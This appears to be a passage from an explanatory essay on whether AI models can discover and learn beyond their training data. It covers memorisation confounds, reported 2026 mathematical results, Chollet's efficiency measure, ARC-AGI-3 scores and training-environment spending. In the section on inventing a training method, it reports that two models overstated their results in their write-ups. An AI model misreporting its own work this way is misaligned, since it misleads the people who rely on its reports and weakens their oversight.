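If these models failed to discover relativity, we would learn little about coverage, because the models are weak. Luo and colleagues found that the GPT-1900 base model scored 23.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where guessing would score about 25%. A model that does no better than guessing on those questions is unlikely to discover relativity, whatever its training data contain.

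Telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would be easier, but Yakura and colleagues point out that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much that knowledge can matter. It gave an open model with 20 billion parameters two competing explanations of scientific findings and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. Three of the five cases were historical and two were invented.

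| Case | Original names | Names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All | 87% | 48% |

Guessing scores 50%. The model apparently relied on recognising the episode, and it could still recognise relativity after the disguise because the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies it. Five cases and one fairly small model are too few for a general conclusion about scientific judgement, but the table shows that a modern model can seem to repeat a discovery when it is only remembering it.

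### Papers published after the cutoff

Testing a modern model on recent work avoids the weakness of historical models. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into interactive investigations. The model is given a research topic, proposes a question, designs a study, receives the paper's results and decides what to do next. At the end, it states its conclusions, and another model compares them with the paper's.

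Cui tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training cutoff than on earlier ones. Cui takes this as evidence that the models interpolate within familiar science and cannot extrapolate reliably to new science, but adds that this interpretation needs testing with stricter controls.

The drop suggests that memory had raised the scores on the older papers, which the models might have read. It is weaker evidence about the newer papers. InquiTree also rewards memory, because it accepts a proposed study only if its description is similar enough to one in the paper. A sensible experiment that is not in the paper counts as a failure and triggers a hint. A model that remembers the paper therefore has an advantage, and a good scientist who had not read it might score badly.

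There are also only 30 papers, and which of them count as new depends on the model's cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a listed cutoff of September 2025, so only papers published after that count as new for it.

A training cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a later paper is new to the model. Many developers do not disclose exact cutoff dates or say what they added in later training, and Luo and colleagues note that the date a developer reports can differ from the effective one. Scientists often share their findings in preprints and conference talks months before a journal publishes them. A new question may also be a reworded version of an old one. A cutoff is therefore most useful when the problem is famous enough that someone would have noticed an earlier solution.

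### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Open problems in mathematics come closest to this ideal. One of the best known concerns the multiplication of square matrices, which are grids of numbers with as many rows as columns. The usual method for two grids with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $n^3$ operations. For $n = 2$ it needs eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The same trick works when the entries are themselves blocks of numbers, so each doubling of $n$ multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. The number of operations then grows as

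$$n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

By 2024, mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone contains $n^2$ numbers. Many experts expected the true value to be 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

In October 2026, OpenAI published a method, found by an internal model, whose exponent comes as close as one likes to 9/4. On November 24 it published the model's proof that no method can do better. As *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports, any method for multiplying two such grids exactly needs at least

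$$\left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2}\, n^{9/4} \right\rceil$$

multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For grids with a million rows and columns, that is about 16 trillion, although the answer has only a trillion entries.

The proof relies on the seemingly unrelated problem of checking whether a list contains a repeated item. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains that the proof starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many of these networks, each working on its own list, into a single network too small for the task, which is a contradiction.

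Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, two complexity theorists who read the paper, found that it contains a new limit on checking lists, though some news reports describe that limit as already known. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the proof shows that a circuit of logic gates needs at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates to check a list of $n$ items, for some positive constant $a$. Earlier bounds for comparable problems on general circuits grew only in proportion to $n$, and researchers had been trying to improve on them since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not presented this result as a separate discovery, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone on the team noticed its significance before publication.

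A model that repeated the experts' opinion would have answered 2, so imitation does not explain the October result. By November, 9/4 was the best known upper bound, and anyone could have guessed that it was the true value, but they would still have needed a proof. The training data very probably covered the ingredients, including sorting networks, Strassen's work and the theory of circuits. It did not contain a way to connect them that gives 9/4, unless someone had already solved this problem, one of the most studied in computer science, without announcing it.

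For less famous problems, the label "open" is weaker evidence that the training data contained no solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that people had solved some of them years earlier. A model might also draw on unpublished work. After OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that it may have used his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026).

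### How many problems, and how many counterexamples

Leaks of this kind could explain a few solutions, but hardly the number solved in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found a similar share in the collection that OpenAI released on October 6, where 78 of 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. The share matters because a fast program can disprove a general statement by trying many cases until it finds one in which the statement fails, while a proof has to cover every case, often infinitely many.

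The amount of computation used for the October results is also evidence against blind search. *New Math from OpenAI*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model worked mostly from a single prompt and used about three hours' worth of computation per solution. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this means 1 to 20 million tokens. As the earlier count of combinations showed, that is enough to try only a tiny fraction of the possible chains of steps, so the model must have learned which steps were promising.

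OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it solved roughly 9% of them. The company has not said which problems the model failed to solve, so researchers cannot tell where its ability ends or check whether the solved problems were closer to published results than the unsolved ones.

### New answers, new combinations and new methods

Every solution to an open problem gives a new answer, but the proof may use only known methods that nobody had combined for this purpose. A proof that introduces a new method goes further, because it also gives mathematicians a new tool.

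Many of the October proofs seem to be new combinations. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that they often joined ideas from distant branches of mathematics and drew on more knowledge than any one person has. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. OpenAI's model used this trick, along with two papers that had applied it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He was stunned by the solutions and called them deeply creative, although he recognised the main tool as his own.

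Coverage and generalisation both contributed. Without Sauer's papers in its training data, the model might not have had the trick. But the papers did not say that the trick would work on those two problems, and mathematicians who knew it had not noticed this either.

Establishing that a method is new is harder, because every method consists of smaller steps that somebody has used before. A practical test is whether other people can apply it to different problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the main technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture, so the method passes this test. The original result was a counterexample, so counterexamples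 can also contain new methods.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he calls the argument a descendant of one Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers.

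The general strategy came from earlier work. Alpöge contributed part of the plan, which was to combine two very different ideas from a simpler setting, one of them new. Claude then suggested the step that surprised him most, which was to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, whose length grows as the square root of the range of numbers considered. Alpöge writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

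Nobody can yet say which category most of the October papers belong to. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of the "clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers", but he wrote this within three days of their release, and many run to over 100 pages. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what the breakthroughs are. In September, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had warned that using open problems as a benchmark could end lines of research without producing new techniques. They were concerned with what mathematics gains from the solutions, but a proof that adds little to mathematics can still be well beyond anything in the training data.

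### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent outside mathematics in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked them to devise a training method for AI systems that would match a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

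Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their higher scores could reflect greater ability, knowledge of the answer or both. Such a test loses much of its value once training data include the solution.

The contrast with mathematics could have causes other than distance from the training data. A model working on mathematics can check each step of a proof by logic alone, whereas a training method has to be tried out, and each trial takes time and money and gives a noisy result. OpenAI also used an unreleased model for its October proofs, so the two results come from different systems. Both 15% of the gain on one task and 9% of 4,000 problems are partial successes, and neither figure shows what limits the model.

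### The argument that models cannot exceed their data

Some researchers believe that there is a fixed limit. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models cannot produce valid scientific data beyond what they call the novelty horizon. A task lies beyond it if at least one of these conditions holds:

- it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data
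- it requires causal reasoning that is not encoded in the correlations the model has learned
- it requires information from after the end of the training data.

The researchers tested this with an electrical circuit in which diodes limit the voltage during a short circuit. A language model wrote programs to generate measurements, once from basic information and once from a full description of the experiment. They then compared the programs' output with real measurements.

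The generated data were clearly wrong. In the real data, resistance calculated from voltage and current differed from the measured pattern by about 0.006 ohms, because instruments are noisy. In the generated data, the difference was about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, which is only rounding error. Even when given the full description, the model placed all the voltages below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect.

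The voltage error is a failure of physical reasoning. The missing noise is weaker evidence, because a program that calculates one quantity from the others will make them agree perfectly unless someone adds noise. A physicist without the apparatus would also have to make up the readings, since no one can deduce an instrument's exact readings from its description. One failed task also doesn't show that all such tasks are impossible.

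The conditions do not define a useful limit. Balestriero and colleagues showed that nearly every new photograph lies outside the convex hull of the training photographs, yet image models still classify new photographs. The condition about causal reasoning is hard to test because, whenever a model succeeds, one can say that its training data must have encoded the reasoning.

The condition about dates combines two different cases. A model could not infer who won the 1936 election from text written before 1931, because the answer depends on events that had not happened. By contrast, the exponent of matrix multiplication was already 9/4 in 1969. It followed from definitions that Strassen could have written down, but nobody had worked it out. A model can therefore reach a conclusion that people first reached after its training data were written, if that conclusion follows from what the data contain.

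Kimuya and colleagues could reply that such proofs only recombine known mathematics and so lie within the horizon. But then the horizon includes everything derivable from the training data, including a great deal that no human knows. The claim may be true in that form, but it no longer implies that models cannot make discoveries.

A more careful version of the argument concerns new assumptions. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives the example of Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in discrete amounts, an idea with no place in classical mechanics. It also cites Tom Zahavy's *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), which argues that Einstein reached general relativity by leaping to a new principle, without starting from a decisive conflict between Newton's theory and the data. Zahavy doubts that models could do the same without sensory experience of the physical world.

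The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute this, because a proof starts from accepted axioms, while a new physical theory may have to change its starting assumptions. They do weaken the general claim that models can only repeat familiar patterns. The best evidence on whether models can form new assumptions would come from a much stronger historical model or from an artificial world with unfamiliar laws, but neither test has given a clear answer so far.

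### Discoveries and facts seen only once

One can also ask which training data help a model go further, rather than look for a fixed limit. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from monofacts, which are facts that occur exactly once in the data. Suppose that 1,000 documents each state one fact, and that 200 of these facts occur only once. If any of those 200 documents had arrived last, its fact would have been new. The chance that the next document contains a new fact is therefore about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard measure of how much a sample has missed.

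Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used the estimate in 2024 to explain why language models make false statements. A model that reproduces the statistics of its data well should give about that much probability to statements it has not seen, and most unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries must also come from the unseen statements. They assume that there is a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to false statements on this frontier then satisfies

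$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{false statements}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If every candidate has a 25% chance of being true, the model makes three false statements for each discovery. The researchers also prove that the probability of producing a discovery is at most about

$$\beta\,(\hat\mu + \text{CE})$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the monofact rate and CE measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the statistics of the data. With a monofact rate of 20%, $\beta$ at 50% and no such departure, at most about 10% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

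To test the theory, they trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes that produce a given pattern of gene activity. They varied the monofact rate in the training data and counted how many proposals exactly matched results published after the models' cutoffs. Higher monofact rates led to more discoveries in both fields and in two model families. The diversity of the training data did not explain the effect, which weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

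Seeing many facts once seems to prepare a model for new facts better than seeing fewer facts repeatedly, so the experiments support a link between coverage and discovery that involves more than copying. The bound limits how often a model states something true and new when it generates statements freely, but it doesn't limit what reasoning can achieve. The term CE also allows a higher rate for a model that departs from the statistics of its data, as a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems may do.

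The proportion of false statements also matters less when checking is quick. An AI model that writes proofs can be useful even if it produces 99 wrong proofs for each correct one, as long as a proof checker rejects the wrong ones within minutes. The same error rate would be a bigger problem in chemistry, where it may take weeks in a laboratory to rule out a single formula.

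## Training on more tasks versus learning new tasks efficiently

AI models have proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, yet a model may need thousands of practice attempts to learn an office program that a new employee learns in a week. Ordinary test scores don't capture this difference because they measure what a system can do after training, not how much training it needed. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers who want to build general intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns.

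### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Skill is how well a system performs a task. Skill-acquisition efficiency is how much skill it gains on new tasks for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must be good at learning. But developers can make a machine skilled at a task without making it good at learning, by programming in the solution or supplying unlimited training data.

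Chollet gives the extreme example of a program that stores practice situations, each with a good action, and handles a new situation by taking the action stored with the most similar one. With enough practice data, it could master any video game without getting better at learning. OpenAI Five, a real case, played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

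Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalisation.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after dense training | A classifier that tells new cat pictures from new dog pictures |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
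| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

New levels of CoinRun, the platform game described earlier, test only local generalisation on this scale, because they come from the same generator as the training levels.

He also distinguishes system-centric generalisation, where the situation is new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it is new to the system's developers as well. Suppose an engineer studies a type of IQ puzzle and writes a program that solves it. Each test puzzle is new to the program, but the engineer has already worked out how to solve puzzles of that type. The same applies to a language model if its developers anticipated a type of task and generated practice material for it.

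### Chollet's ratio

Chollet defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures everything except skill by the length of computer programs. If $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s \mid t)$ is the length when $t$ is already available, then

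$$\text{generalisation difficulty} = \frac{H(\text{solution} \mid \text{training solution, initial system})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

Here the training solution is the shortest program that performs perfectly in the training situations, and the solution is the shortest program that performs well enough in the test. The ratio is the share of the solution that remains to be found. It is zero if the training solution works in the test.

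Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 100 bits of relevant knowledge and needs 400 more from practice, so its priors and experience add up to 0.5 of the solution's length. System B starts with 700 bits and needs 300 more, for a total of 1. If both reach the same skill and the task is equally difficult for them, A's score is twice as high. The actual gap would probably be larger, because B starts with more knowledge and so has less to work out.

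Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for a task, and because the choice of tasks and their values is subjective. Chollet also concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar knowledge. This rules out comparing a person with a model trained on much of the web, which is the comparison that interests most people.

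He presents the definition as a useful guide, not the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about his proposal, doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later called ARC-AGI-1, as a practical substitute for the formula. He wanted a test that nobody could practise for. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object.

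*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how developers can prepare a model for puzzle benchmarks. The model invents similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover the space of puzzles densely. The foundation believes this has happened, by accident or design, with both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

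Its published evidence is one line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's usual colour code, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. This shows that the model knew the format, but it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles and discussions of them rather than from training on millions of invented puzzles.

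ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover by experiment what the controls do and how to win. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the designers made harder than the public games and deliberately different from them. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions.

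The score for a level depends on the number of actions the system takes, $a$, compared with a human baseline, $h$:

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and the official test stops it at five times as many. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that completed only the first level of every game, taking five times as many actions as people, would score 0.27%.

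At launch, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%, so both had made almost no progress in the games. According to the paper, people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in September and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted set-up in November. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

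### One model with two kinds of memory

The two set-ups differ in what information they retain between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
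| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better on the adapted set-up with reasoning turned off than on the standard one with maximum reasoning. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so differences in what it had learned about games cannot explain the gap.

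A better explanation is that the standard set-up itself creates a distribution shift. OpenAI says in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it trains and deploys its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation history. The official test of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, discarded that reasoning, and the model scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, although apparently on the easier public games.

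The adapted score is therefore the better measure of how well Astra can work out an unfamiliar game. The standard score shows that Astra is worse at this when it has to rely on an unfamiliar kind of memory. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and argues that a future general intelligence should succeed under the standard conditions too.

The format of the games may have held back models in other ways. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines ARC-AGI-3 scores. If so, the low scores at launch partly reflect the difficulty of reading a picture as a grid of numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, because software with handwritten strategies raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% without changing the format. The same software left the score at 0% in another game. The first result shows that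 the format does not make every game impossible, but it could still be a handicap.

### Had Astra practised on similar games?

On the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The count starts when the model enters a new game, so it measures efficiency within that game and excludes earlier training. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, Chollet's formula would include that practice in the denominator, lowering the measured efficiency.

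ARC Prize's report on Astra does not say whether OpenAI did this, and nobody outside the company can currently confirm it or rule it out. The foundation's official leaderboard excludes scores on public games and scores that depend on custom software. This is how the foundation tries to discount special preparation, but it cannot inspect the training data. OpenAI had access to the public games for about six months before Astra's release, and a model that programs well could have written many more.

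Results from the annual ARC Prize competition suggest how much preparation can achieve. Entrants must run their systems offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard set-up, though the two were tested on different sets of private games. The games were not entirely new to the developers, who knew what kind to expect.

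However, hand-built strategies may not be the main reason for such scores. ARC Prize (2026) noted that one winning entry from an earlier round, based on an open model from OpenAI, did best with all its extra components switched off.

Even if Astra had practised on similar games, it still had to discover the rules of each private game while playing. Memory of other games could only help it guess what to try. The model had learned how to learn games of this kind. The scores do not show how far this ability extends, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

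### What the labs buy

One view of recent progress is that frontier training mostly adds tasks to the training distribution, without making models much better at tasks far from it. The gains of 2025 fit this view fairly well, since they were largest in areas that developers had trained for directly, such as programming. The paper on ARC-AGI-3 similarly argues that reasoning models can automate a field if the base model has enough knowledge of it and answers can be checked exactly, so their reasoning remains tied to that knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous competition, also describes frontier reasoning as limited by knowledge coverage.

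The market for training environments gives some support to this view. A training environment is a simulated workplace where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people who build or use these environments. AI companies buy copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg financial terminal, with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates or making a table of revenue by region. Business tasks like these are a major area of growth.

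A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of Slack may cost $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At those task prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

The purchase of practice software such as a $300,000 copy of Slack is evidence that skills models learn in one program do not transfer well enough to others. A model that learned new software as easily as an office worker does would have little need for such a copy. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

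But a company that believed varied practice would produce a general learner would also buy many environments. One researcher wanted tasks to share skills, which suggests that some buyers hope for transfer. Companies might also want reliability, just as an employer might pay to train a clever new accountant on its own software because mistakes are expensive. The spending shows that current models benefit from targeted practice, but not that they improve only on the tasks they practise.

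In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans, meaning that they learn far less from each example. They need a simulator in which they can repeat a task thousands of times, as well as a way to check answers. This could explain why progress on using ordinary websites was slower than progress in programming. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software to repair, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

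Patel also states the optimists' reply. A company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations, so inefficient training may be acceptable. Users care about how quickly the finished model learns within a conversation, and that has been improving.

### Practice at learning

Researchers call this second kind of learning in-context learning. The model picks up a task from examples or experience in its input, while its parameters stay the same. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues tested how many training tasks a model needs before it can learn new ones in this way. They trained small transformers on linear regression, where each task is a hidden list of eight weights $w$. The model sees several inputs $x_k$ with their noisy outputs,

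$$y_k = w \cdot x_k + \text{noise}$$

and has to predict the output for another input. The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random and used only those for training.

There are two good strategies. One is to compare the examples with every training task and average the tasks' weights according to how well each fits:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

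Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of training task $i$ on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the best possible method for the training tasks, but it can never produce weights outside the range of those it knows. The other strategy, ridge regression, calculates the weights directly from the examples:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists their outputs. It uses no memory of particular tasks, so it works just as well on new ones.

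With few training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had memorised them. Beyond a threshold of more than ten thousand tasks, it behaved much like ridge regression and could solve new tasks nearly as well as the ideal method. Close matches in the training data do not explain this, because even with 16,000 random tasks, the nearest one to a typical new task differs from it by about a third of the length of the new task's weight vector. The model had moved from memorising tasks to a general way of learning them, although memorising would have been slightly better for the training tasks.

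However, all the tasks were linear, and the new ones came from the same random process as the training ones, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model could learn a curve. Lake and Baroni's network, which was trained on many small artificial languages, had the same limitation.

In 2023, Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent team found a similar effect in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds with different goals and hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. The team trained an agent that had several attempts at each task and learned to use the early ones to experiment. On new tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, without any change to its parameters. Training on a larger pool of tasks made it adapt better.

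Training can also improve the rule that updates a network's parameters. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by David Silver used a computer to search for a reinforcement-learning rule by training many agents on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule also worked very well on the Procgen games, which were not used in the search, and adding more environments to the search produced a better rule. The Procgen result is stronger evidence of generality than success on new levels of a familiar game, although both collections consist of simple two-dimensional games.

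Astra's results in 2026 fit the same pattern on a larger scale. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve, but Astra usually needed fewer. It also developed its own shorthand for recording the positions of objects and the effects of controls, which helped it plan. It had acquired a method for investigating an unfamiliar system, whether its training included similar games or only programming and other kinds of work.

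The distinction between training on more tasks and getting better at learning new ones is therefore not entirely sharp. If training includes enough cases of learning an unknown game, learning an unknown game becomes a task that training covers. The model still has to learn each new game, but it has practised that kind of learning. This leaves the question of whether it can efficiently learn tasks that have to be learned in a different way.

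### When coverage is wide enough

If a model handles nearly everything people ask of it, its users may not care whether it learns efficiently or had an enormous amount of training. Chollet agrees that performance on a task is the right measure when one wants only that task done, as specified. A company that needs software to complete standard tax forms has little reason to care whether the software could also learn unrelated tasks.

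The strength of this argument depends on how many different tasks there are. Suppose people ask for a billion kinds of task, and the $k$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, roughly as with words in ordinary text. Suppose also that practice on one kind does not help with any other, and that covering each kind costs $1,000.

| Kinds of task covered | Cost | Share of requests covered |
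|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 billion | 68% |
| 10 million | $10 billion | 78% |
| 100 million | $100 billion | 89% |
| 1 billion | $1 trillion | 100% |

Each additional 11 percentage points of task coverage requires ten times the resources of the previous 11. Even if training covered 89% of tasks, it would have only about a 10% chance of covering every task in a project that combined 20 chosen at random. A system that could learn the missing tasks efficiently would therefore be very valuable.

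Both assumptions are too pessimistic for ordinary computer work. Skills do transfer between similar programs, and Patel expects models to become good enough at programming to build accurate copies of websites, which would make wide training coverage much cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as a new leader in using computers and browsers, so the weakness Patel described may already be shrinking. For common digital tasks with clear answers, wide coverage may well make the distinction between training on more tasks and learning new ones efficiently unimportant in practice.

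### Where efficient learning still matters

Easily built training environments are less help with events that have hardly ever happened. Developers can simulate an unprecedented financial crisis, but the simulation will contain their assumptions about how banks and customers would react. A model that practises in it a million times may become very good at handling a crisis that differs from the real one. When the real crisis begins, the model will have to learn from a few days of unusual data.

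Other tasks are common but impossible to repeat under identical conditions. Patel's examples are building a company, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech made the difference. Patel regards it as an open question whether a general problem-solver trained in other environments might still do well at these tasks, but he doubts that practice on short office tasks will teach a model to run a business for years.

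A model that starts a new job needs somewhere to store what it learns. An employee gradually learns how an organisation works, whom to ask for help and which mistakes to avoid. Much of this information does not exist until the work begins, so training could not have included it. A model can keep this information in its context, but that takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. During training, by contrast, the model stored an average of only 0.075 bits per token in its parameters.

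Storing the lessons in the parameters would save space, but ordinary training needs far more examples than one job provides. Patel discusses two possible solutions. After a week on the job, the model could train a fresh copy of itself to make the same predictions it now makes, but without the record of that week. More speculatively, it could build a simulation of the job and practise there. If either method worked well, a model could become good at a job its developers had never prepared it for.

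The distinction also matters for forecasting progress. If wider training coverage is the main cause of progress, abilities should improve first where environments are cheap and answers are easy to check, and forecasters could learn a lot from which environments labs are buying. If models are becoming better learners, they should also improve in fields where nobody has bought or built an environment. Reinforcement learning may contribute to both wider coverage and better learning, whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

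Forecasters could test this by choosing unusual tasks, keeping them private, and measuring how much experience each new model needs to reach a fixed level of skill. A steady fall in that amount would suggest that newer models learn more efficiently, provided that developers had not started training on similar tasks. To check that, forecasters would need a list of each model's training environments, which companies treat as a trade secret.
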